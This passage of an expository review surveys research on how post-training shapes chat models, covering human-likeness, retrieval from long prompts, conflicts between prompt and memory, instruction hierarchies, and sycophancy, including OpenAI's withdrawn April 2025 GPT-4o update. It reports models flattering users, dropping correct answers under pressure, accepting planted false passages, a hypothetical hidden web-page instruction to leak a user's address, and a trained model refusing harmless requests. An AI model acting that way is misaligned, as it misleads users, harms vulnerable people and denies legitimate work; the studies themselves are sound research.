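In this study, reinforcement learning made a chat model more human-like by the standard the researchers chose. The measured gain probably overstates the improvement, because the reinforcement learning used the same judge and the same combinations of characters and situations as the test. The researchers also didn't ask people whether the conversations seemed human. But the share of conversations that met the standard for taking initiative, by asking follow-up questions or steering the topic, fell from 97% after SFT to 88% after reinforcement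 learning, and the shares for two other qualities fell by one percentage point each.

### When likeness to people is useful

Researchers use language models to simulate participants in surveys and experiments, and developers build simulated patients and students for training therapists and teachers. These simulations need to reproduce human mistakes and variety. For example, a simulated student who never misunderstands a lesson is of little use to a new teacher. The results on Psych-201 suggest that a base model, or one fine-tuned on human behaviour, is a better starting point than a chat model, although most simulation studies have used chat models because they are easier to prompt.

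An assistant that answers factual questions should not copy people's mistakes. A user who asks whether "seaplane" is a word wants the right answer, not the range of answers that participants gave, so a higher loss on Psych-201 is not a defect for this user. Training that makes a model a better assistant can also make it worse at modeling people, and researchers who want both abilities may need two models.

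Grounding acts are different, because they can improve the assistant's answers. A counsellor who sees a sign of suicidal intent asks about it before giving advice, and a chatbot that people use for support should do the same. A good professional asks when the answer would change what to do next, and this is a better standard for assistants than the average conversation partner or a fixed rate of questions. Asking also has limits, since models tend to do worse when a task is spread over several turns.

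Questions can even lead users to trust an answer too readily. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying earbuds. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received prepared answers, and two out of three answers broke a requirement the user had stated. In one case, the user needed a lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. The answer matched the user's reply but gave a two-week delivery time.

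People who had answered questions were more satisfied and spent less time reading, 55 seconds on average compared with 81. They accepted 52% of the flawed answers without changes, compared with 39% in the other group, and 76% of the correct answers, compared with 61%. Part of the increase in acceptance may be reasonable, because the answers they received fitted their preferences better, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of being asked. But most of the additional mistakes they accepted were in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of answers with a flaw there, and 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere. Being asked about one preference seems to have reassured people about requirements that the assistant had never checked.

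A model that resembles a person can also mislead people about what they are talking to. In the test by Song and colleagues, a conversation is invalid if the model mentions being an AI. Yet the researchers recommend that any deployed system disclose that it is an AI, especially to emotionally vulnerable people. A chatbot that follows this advice and still passes the test would have to disclose this outside the conversation, such as in an on-screen notice.

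## Facts in the prompt against facts in memory

A chat model that answers questions about a supplied document has to use the text in its prompt, even when the facts stored in its weights suggest a different answer. Researchers measure this with two tests. One hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to retrieve that sentence's content. The other puts a false statement in the prompt and checks whether the model repeats it or gives the answer it learned in pretraining. Base and chat models differ on both tests, but only the differences in retrieval are clearly a loss.

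### Finding a hidden sentence

The retrieval test is known as "needle in a haystack". *Compress, Gather, and Recompute* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the haystack is a set of essays by Paul Graham. The needle is a sentence claiming that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to have a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The model must then name the best thing to do in the city. Memory is little help with such an arbitrary claim, so a correct answer almost certainly comes from the prompt.

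Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, ran this test on eight open-weight models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They tested the base version of each model, and the chat version both with and without its chat template. Each score is the average share of the needle's keywords that appear in the output, over 400 trials that combine 20 text lengths with 20 needle positions. Because a base model may not answer a question at all, the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer and let the model complete it. When they used the template, they put these words in the assistant's turn, and the essays and the question in the user's turn.

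| Keywords recalled (%) | Base model | Chat model without template | Chat model with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 98.9 | 96.1 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 99.6 | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.9 | 98.2 | 95.6 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 100 | 99.0 | 94.1 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
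| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |

With the template, six of the eight chat models did worse than their base models. All eight did better without it, although three improved by less than one point. The chat models could therefore still retrieve after post-training, but they did so less reliably in the format people normally use. The larger Llama 2 is a partial exception, since removing the template recovered less than two thirds of its loss.

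Supplying the opening words also made the test easier than ordinary use. Without them, six of the eight chat models scored even lower, and Mistral v0.3 fell to 72.0%.

### Attention to the user's text

Wang and colleagues suspect that chat models learn to give less weight to text the template marks as the user's. To check this, they measured attention as each model produced the first token of its answer. They added up the attention weights on the user's text and on the assistant's opening words, left out the template's own markers, and rescaled the rest. In every model, the template shifted attention from the user's text to the assistant's words.

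The measurement covers one attention head in one middle layer, chosen because it attended most to the user's text without the template. A head chosen for its high value in one condition will tend to have a lower value in another, so part of the drop may come from the selection. The shift also appeared in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, where both models retrieved the needle perfectly, so lower attention is not enough to cause a failure.

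The researchers got more direct evidence by intervening on the model's attention. In one head per layer, they multiplied the attention to everything except the user's text by a factor α below 1, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. If 60% of a head's attention goes to the user's text, an α of 0.5 shrinks the remaining 40% to 20%, and rescaling raises the user's share to 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

Steering raised the retrieval score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 0.921 to 0.938, closing a little under half of the gap to its score without the template, 0.958. The starting score differs slightly from the one in the table, which averages four wordings of the prompt. The smaller Llama 2 chat model already scored above 0.99, so it had little room to improve. On DROP, a reading test whose questions require counting, sorting or adding up facts from a passage, steering lowered the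 larger model's score from 46.2 to 45.8.

The changes are small, and the researchers chose the best of six values of α for each model on the retrieval test itself. The experiment supports the idea that attention contributes to the problem, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not fully explain it.

### Training examples that need the context

The researchers trace the bias to the SFT data. If a user asks for the capital of France and the base model has already memorized it, the model can learn to answer using little of the prompt beyond the question. A dataset full of such examples could train it to give little weight to user text.

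Their remedy is to mark the examples in which the user's text matters. The researchers run each conversation through a small chat model. For each token of the reply, they record the highest attention that any head in a middle layer gives to the user's messages. If these values average more than 0.6 across the reply, they count the example as context-dependent and add a special marker to the user's message. Only 10 to 23% of the examples in three popular SFT datasets passed this threshold. After training, a user can add the same marker to a request that depends on a document.

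Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on each dataset, with and without the marker. The marker improved retrieval in six of the nine comparisons, made no difference in two and made it slightly worse in one. The largest gain was from 34% to 70%, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, the marker improved scores in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

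The marker can have side effects, because the model may associate it with other features of the marked examples. In three of the nine cases, ratings of general chat quality fell. The largest drop, from 6.5 to 5.7 on a ten-point scale, was in the Llama 2 model that improved most on retrieval.

The choice of dataset made a larger difference than the marker. Without any marker, the same Llama 2 base model retrieved 34% after training on ShareGPT and 98.5% after training on UltraChat, a synthetic dataset. UltraChat had more context-dependent examples (18% compared with 10%), which fits the explanation. But a model trained on WizardLM, which had the most (23%), scored only 74% on much shorter texts, so the share of such examples is not the only factor. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, reports that models trained with context attend to it more strongly.

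### A false fact in the prompt

In the retrieval test, nothing in the model's memory conflicts with the needle. In a knowledge-conflict test, the prompt contradicts something the model probably knows. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, used this kind of test to compare the base and chat versions of three small models on facts about athletes' sports, countries' capitals and official languages, and companies' headquarters.

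One of the prompts is "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". If the model continues with "basketball", it has followed the prompt, and if it continues with "soccer", it has answered from memory. A longer version describes Messi as a professional basketball player drafted by an NBA team, repeats the false claim, and ends with a question about the sport. The table gives context reliance, the share of prompts on which the model gave the false answer.

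| | One false sentence: base | One false sentence: chat | False passage: base | False passage: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.65 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.87 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The chat models were much harder than the base models to mislead with a single false sentence, but a coherent false passage still misled them easily. After a single false sentence, context reliance was 0.65 to 0.87 in the base models and 0.22 to 0.37 in the chat models. After a coherent false passage, both kinds of model gave the false answer 88 to 100% of the time.

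The chat template cannot explain this drop, because Pandere and colleagues did not use one and gave the base and chat models exactly the same tokens. Wang and colleagues found that retrieval mostly recovered once they removed the template. The two studies therefore seem to have found different effects of post-training, since only the effect Wang and colleagues found depends largely on the role markers.

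The missing template also makes the test unlike a conversation. The prompt states a sentence in full, then starts it again and stops partway through. A model that predicts ordinary text can sensibly continue by repeating the earlier word, whatever it has stored about Messi. The base models' high reliance on the prompt may therefore be partly copying, and the drop may partly reflect less copying by chat models.

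The two kinds of prompt differ in more than coherence. The passage is longer, states the false answer three to five times, and ends in a question-and-answer format. Any of these differences could make the model more likely to follow it.

### The same attention heads decide

Pandere and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that settle the conflict. Before turning its output into probabilities, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. For the Messi prompt, the quantity to explain is

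$$L = \text{logit}(\text{basketball}) - \text{logit}(\text{soccer})$$

If L is 1, the model treats "basketball" as e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as "soccer". The researchers scored each attention head by how much a small change in its output would change L. Context heads raise L, favoring the answer in the prompt, and memory heads lower it.

Post-training could reverse the answer in two ways. It could bring in different heads, which the paper calls rewiring, or change the influence of the existing ones, which it calls gating. Suppose a context head adds 3 to L in the base model and a memory head subtracts 2 (these numbers are invented). L is then 1, and the model writes "basketball". If post-training halves the context head's contribution, L becomes −0.5 and the model writes "soccer". This is gating, because the same two heads still have the same roles.

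The evidence favours gating. For the single-sentence prompts, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same in a base model and its chat version, far more than chance would produce. In both versions, most of these heads were in the upper half of the network. The researchers also scored each head from −1 (it supports only the memory answer) to +1 (it supports only the context answer), and only two or three heads in each family switched from favouring one answer to favouring the other. The connections between components changed more than the heads did. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, where 1 means identical sets. The researchers had decided in advance to count values below 0.3 as rewiring, so they call the results for Gemma and Qwen ambiguous.

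To test whether these heads cause the answer, they replaced the output of the five strongest context heads with its average value, which removes the information specific to the prompt. Doing the same to five random heads in the upper layers changed context reliance by 0.03 or less on average.

| Context reliance after one false sentence | Base model | Base model, five context heads disabled | Chat model | Chat model, five context heads disabled |
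|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Disabling five heads in the Qwen base model brought its reliance almost to the chat model's level, so a change in a few heads would be enough to produce the chat model's behaviour. This doesn't prove that post-training produced the behaviour that way. The index measures which answer a head supports rather than how strongly, and its average barely moved. The claim that post-training turned these heads towards memory is an inference from stable heads and changed behaviour. A stricter test would be to copy the heads' activity from a chat model into its base model and check whether the answers change accordingly.

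Pandere and colleagues expect that tools for steering base models through these heads will also work on chat models. The overlap makes this likely for the models they tested, which have at most 4 billion parameters. The method requires single-token answers, which excluded all the questions about book authors and company founders. Of the remaining prompts, 61 to 70% concern athletes and their sports.

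### Other families and other wordings

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a larger comparison using the same collection of facts, found that post-training did not consistently make models rely more or less on memory. It tested 31 models, including base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 with up to 14 billion parameters. The standard prompt states a falsehood and then asks a question, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The table shows how post-training changed the share of answers from memory, in percentage points.

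| | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All six kinds of fact | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

After post-training, Ministral-3 Instruct relied more on memory, as did the three models of Pandere and colleagues. Qwen3 and the reasoning version of Ministral-3 relied more on the prompt. Since the two versions of Ministral-3 changed in opposite directions, the direction seems to depend on the kind of post-training. The duration of post-training may matter too, because *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that reliance on context rises and then falls during instruction tuning.

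The wording of the question can matter more than the training. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, replacing the question with a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. The drop that Pandere and colleagues measured therefore holds for their prompts but is not a general property of chat models. Qwen2.5 moved towards memory in one study and Qwen3 moved towards the prompt in the other, which could be due to either the models or the wording.

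A coherent passage has a more reliable effect than a false sentence. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the false answer a higher probability, by a median of 0.19. Unrelated text of similar length had no consistent effect across model families, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

### When following the prompt is right

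Lower context reliance is a fault if the prompt is right and a merit if it is wrong. Suppose that a prompt contradicts a model's memory and that exactly one of them is correct. Let q be the chance that the prompt is the correct one, $c_T$ the rate at which the model follows true prompts, and $c_F$ the rate at which it follows false ones. Its accuracy is then

$$q\,c_T + (1 - q)(1 - c_F)$$

The calculation ignores replies that give neither answer. If a model cannot tell true prompts from false ones, it follows both at the same rate. With the Gemma figures for a single sentence, the base model would follow 87% of prompts and the chat model 37%. In a company's document system, where the prompt might be right in 90% of conflicts, the base model would be correct about 80% of the time and the chat model about 40%. With web pages planted to mislead, where the prompt might be right in only 10% of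 conflicts, the figures would be about 20% and 60%.

A good assistant needs a high $c_T$ and a low $c_F$. Pandere and colleagues measured only $c_F$, since every statement they inserted was false. They interpret the drop as healthy scepticism towards unsupported claims, and the models' acceptance of coherent passages is consistent with that. But a model that had become less likely to accept any short correction, including an accurate note that a company has moved its headquarters, would have got the same scores. The hidden-sentence test can't distinguish these explanations either, because it contains no conflict between the prompt and the model's memory.

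A model that relies more on its memory doesn't necessarily recall facts better. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) reports scores of 0.68 for a base model and 0.57 for its instruction-tuned version in a contest that required listing facts without looking anything up. The paper attributes the difference to the models' weights, but the prompting also differed, since the base model completed text and the tuned version answered through its chat interface. If the result holds more widely, some chat models may rely more on memory even though they recall less from it.

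### Larger chat models

Tests of larger models in 2026 did not include base models, so they show how chat models handle conflicts but not what post-training changed. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98%. The small chat models that Pandere and colleagues tested had done so in at most 37% of cases.

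This is partly because the models did not know many of the answers. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But even on the one-third of questions with the best-known subjects, both followed the false sentence 99% of the time. The form of the prompt more likely explains the contrast with the small models, because in a chat, a statement followed by a question looks like information the user wants the model to use.

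Explicit instructions changed the results considerably. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but Llama 4 Maverick still gave it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. When told to use only the document, every model followed it every time. For the commercial models at least, high context reliance is a default that a user can change, so a single percentage is weak evidence of what they can do.

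Some instructions that sound cautious lead to worse results. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models short news-style passages that supported either the true answer or a planted false one. The baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and choose the answer it believed correct. A second prompt told the model to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from it or decline to answer. The results below are for events from before the models' training data ended.

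| | False answers adopted: baseline | With the checking prompt | Correct with a true passage: baseline | With the checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |

One question was which caucus the US politicians Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021. With the baseline prompt, o4-mini gave the right answer, the America First Caucus, whether the passage was true or false. With the checking prompt, the model declined to answer after the true passage and gave the planted answer, "Freedom First Caucus", after the false one. The main problem seems to be that the checking prompt gives the passage priority. In a separate comparison, giving the passage priority without any check led to even more false answers. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority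 to the model's own knowledge restored 82.5 to 98.9% of the correct answers lost with the checking prompt.

At baseline, GPT-5.1 came close to what a good assistant needs, using many true passages well and rejecting more than half of the false ones. But it could do this only where it had knowledge to compare with the passage. On events from after its training data ended, it adopted 92.0% of the false answers and was correct with 86.9% of the true passages. Whatever its instructions, a model cannot recognise a plausible falsehood about something it has never learned unless it can consult another source. Lai and Huang used a language model to write the passages, so the passages may be more uniform than what a search engine would find.

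Larger models can also make both errors, relying on a passage when told to use memory and on memory when told to use the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions and told it which source to use. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it was 89.2% accurate with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible passage that contradicted it, and 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage, an implausible contradiction lowered its accuracy by about 31 points. The conflict hardly affected any of the models when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, which requires little knowledge.

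The same problem can distort research, because many studies use a language model to grade answers. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model was asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the context recommended honey with vinegar and motor oil. The expected answer was yes. The model said yes and repeated the context's advice, but GPT-4o marked the reply as wrong because the advice was dangerous. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models turn true and false data into text. The texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when Kimi K3 was the judge, but the difference was three to four times as large when a DeepSeek model was the judge.

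## System messages, user opinions and earlier turns

A chat prompt may contain a system message from the company that runs the service, the user's questions and opinions, search results, and the model's own earlier replies. The chat template marks where each begins, but the markers have no built-in meaning and the attention formula is the same for all tokens, so post-training has to teach the model how much weight to give each source.

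A model should rank its sources differently for instructions and for facts. It can follow instructions from a user but should not follow those in a web page. On yesterday's election result, though, the web page may be the best source, and the user can be wrong.

### Ranking instructions by speaker

Suppose a bank's system message tells the model to discuss only the bank's services. A user asks for a poem, and a web page the model opens contains a hidden instruction to send the user's address to a stranger. Developers generally want the system message to override the user, and both to override the page. Ordinary example conversations contain few such conflicts, so developers add training examples with them.

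OpenAI researchers described one way to do this in a 2024 paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, and applied it to a version of GPT-3.5. They trained the model to reply as if all the instructions had come from one trusted source when the lower-ranked instructions were compatible with the higher-ranked ones. When the two conflicted, they trained it to reply as if it had never read the lower-ranked ones. The trained model resisted planted instructions better, including types absent from the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

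### Losing the system message in a long output

A model can give the system message top priority and still stop following it. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave two small Qwen2.5 chat models a system message telling them to answer only in French, then had each write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French was 31% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 84% for the one with 1.5 billion.

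Xiang argues that the instruction's influence fades because its share of attention shrinks as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 20-token instruction would get half of it after 20 tokens of output, 9% after 200, and 1% after 2,000. Real attention is uneven, so Xiang also measured the fading directly, by running a model on two different prompts followed by the same text and comparing its internal states at each point. Beyond the first few layers, the difference shrank by roughly a third each time the text doubled in length.

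To counteract this, Xiang increased the attention to the prompt by a factor that grows with the length of the text. At the setting used for the smaller model, the factor is the square root of the ratio of the text's length to the prompt's length. After 2,000 tokens, the weight on each token of a 20-token prompt is therefore multiplied by about ten, before all the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% in the smaller model and from 84% to between 94 and 100% in the larger one. A constant boost of the same average strength worked equally well in the larger model, so the extra attention helped whether or not it grew with the text.

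As a side effect, the boost raised the share of the larger model's outputs with commentary on the instruction itself in their second half from 19% to between 56 and 69%. Much of this was filler, because Xiang forced the models to keep writing after their story had ended. He also ran a more natural test, in which an English-speaking user asked the larger model for one chapter after another over eight turns. The conversation stayed in French throughout in 78% of cases without the boost and 84 to 91% with it. With only 32 conversations per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

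An instruction about which language to use may be unusually easy for a model to keep following, because text already written in French makes more French likely. In another of Xiang's tests, after 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the generated text, but could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase. An instruction to avoid some topic leaves no such trace in the text, so the model might stop following it sooner.

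Xiang measured the fading in models that had only been pretrained, so at least part of the drift seems to come from the architecture and pretraining. He tested the French instruction only on chat models, and it remains an open question whether training on dialogue speeds up or slows the fading.

### Agreement with the user in 2023

Unlike a system message, a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Sydney", contains no instruction. A model that gives such opinions too much weight is sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat for sycophancy.

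In the first of four tests, the user asked for comments on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem. The assistants were more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

In the second, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. An apology does not always lead to a wrong final answer, so the researchers also asked for the answer again. In their example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India.

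In the third test, the user suggested an answer to the question but claimed to be unsure of it. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4. In the fourth, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although each of them could name the true author when asked. One, for example, attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath.

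All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in people's comparisons of replies. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset published by Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

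Six points is a small preference, but training with a weak KL penalty can amplify small preferences. When the researchers optimised replies for the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The human data contain an incentive to agree, but it competes with other incentives, so the result is hard to predict from the data alone.

### User pressure against evidence

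A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test that only counts how often it gives in to the user. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore requires a model to keep its answer when someone merely asserts authority and to change it when the evidence changes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures how often "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?" turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and how often a reference note turns a wrong answer into a correct one. It also presents the note's content as the user's own opinion, to check whether good evidence loses its effect when it comes from the user.

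In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested how chat models respond when a user disagrees with a document. They used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, whose experts rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters had to choose the experts' rating. Some prompts contained only the claim, while others added, in turn, a summary of the evidence, a list of research gaps, and the experts' account of how confident they were. In some versions, the user then pushed for a rating at the opposite end of the scale, for example by saying that several researchers considered the evidence limited.

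The table shows the percentage of correct ratings under this appeal to other researchers.

| | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps too | With the experts' confidence too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |

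Without pressure, Mistral chose the right rating for 52.9% of the bare claims and Qwen2.5 for 50.5%, so the user's remark changed most of their correct answers. The evidence partly protected Mistral and Qwen2.5 from this effect, but the evidence and the list of research gaps made it worse for Llama and Gemma. A list of gaps partly supports a user who calls the evidence weak, so part of this shift may be a reasonable reading of an incomplete text. The errors in the last column are harder to excuse, because those prompts normally contained the experts' own rating and these models still missed it in 41 to 53% of cases.

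The test makes the models look worse than they might in a conversation, because the user's message ended with "Please rate it accordingly". That is an instruction as well as an opinion, and chat models learn to follow instructions. Accuracy on bare claims is also a poor measure of knowledge, since 53.9% of the claims are rated "high" and a model that always gave that answer would match or beat Mistral and Qwen2.5. The smallest Gemma model may look resistant to pressure only because it gave nearly the same answer every time. It scored 54.2% both with and without the appeal to other researchers.

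Larger and newer models also yield to users, but some other sources influence them more. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on difficult multiple-choice questions. For each question that a model could answer correctly, they added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option and varied who made it. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a source presented as reliable supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

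Shapira and colleagues conclude that in much of what researchers call sycophancy, the model is using information in the prompt as it ordinarily does, but giving too much weight to an unsupported claim. In one test for approval-seeking, they told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

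This makes it less likely that the models adjust their answers to their audience. Preference training could still be a cause, because if it rewards agreement in millions of conversations, it can produce a habit of agreeing with any audience. Some effect specific to the user also remained, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third person.

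Models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist good evidence. In a further test, half of the questions were ones that the model had initially got wrong, and the added claim supported the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a reliable source, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much better if only sycophancy is measured, but it also rejected most of the corrections it should have accepted.

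System messages that warned against deferring to the user lowered both the rate at which models agreed with users' errors and the rate at which they accepted corrections from reliable sources. In two small open-weight chat models, researchers also lowered both rates by setting 1,000 of the several billion parameters to zero. They chose these parameters using only examples of sycophancy, and the models' other abilities hardly changed.

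### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product came from a post-training update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also used more recent data and changed how memory was handled. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

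The model flattered users. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company saw these behaviours as risks to mental health, particularly because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

Pre-release tests had mostly looked good, including a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI's standard evaluations did not test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the quantitative results.

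The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward signal. If users reward agreeable replies, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on what users liked at that moment. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

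OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's system message late on Sunday 27 April, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then committed to testing for sycophancy before releases, blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and trying an early test phase with volunteers.

This episode is stronger evidence about post-training than a test of one finished model, because the two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in their latest training. It shows that a change in reward signals can make a chat model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI has not published how much each change contributed, so the role of the thumbs-up data is still the company's best guess. Both versions were chat models, so comparing them doesn't show whether the earlier one already agreed with users more than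 its base model would have.

### When a task arrives in pieces

Users often begin with a vague request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this worsens chat models' performance. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying a database, solving school mathematics problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen chat models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the tasks with both the complete and the split instructions.

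Performance fell by an average of 39% when models received the task in pieces. The paper also reports average scores of 90% for complete instructions and 65% for instructions in pieces, a relative drop of 28%, so the 39% was probably averaged differently. Every model did worse, and the drop appeared even in conversations of two turns. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much wider.

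In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready and mentions the melting last. A model that answers as soon as the user has given the rate and the target will write "three hours", perhaps with a full calculation. When the user adds that snowballs melt, the prompt still contains the earlier answer, and the model may adjust that answer when it should redo the calculation.

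Laban and colleagues found that this pattern was widespread. The models wrote long replies, offered complete solutions too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on their earlier attempts. The scoring was generous because a conversation ended successfully as soon as any attempt was correct. To check that splitting the text had not lost information, the researchers also presented all the pieces at once as a list.

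Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its last reply worse. They took finished conversations from the same benchmark, replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. With five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, it rose by about 0.07. That gain stayed the same when they repeated the word to match the original reply's length, so it does not come just from a shorter prompt.

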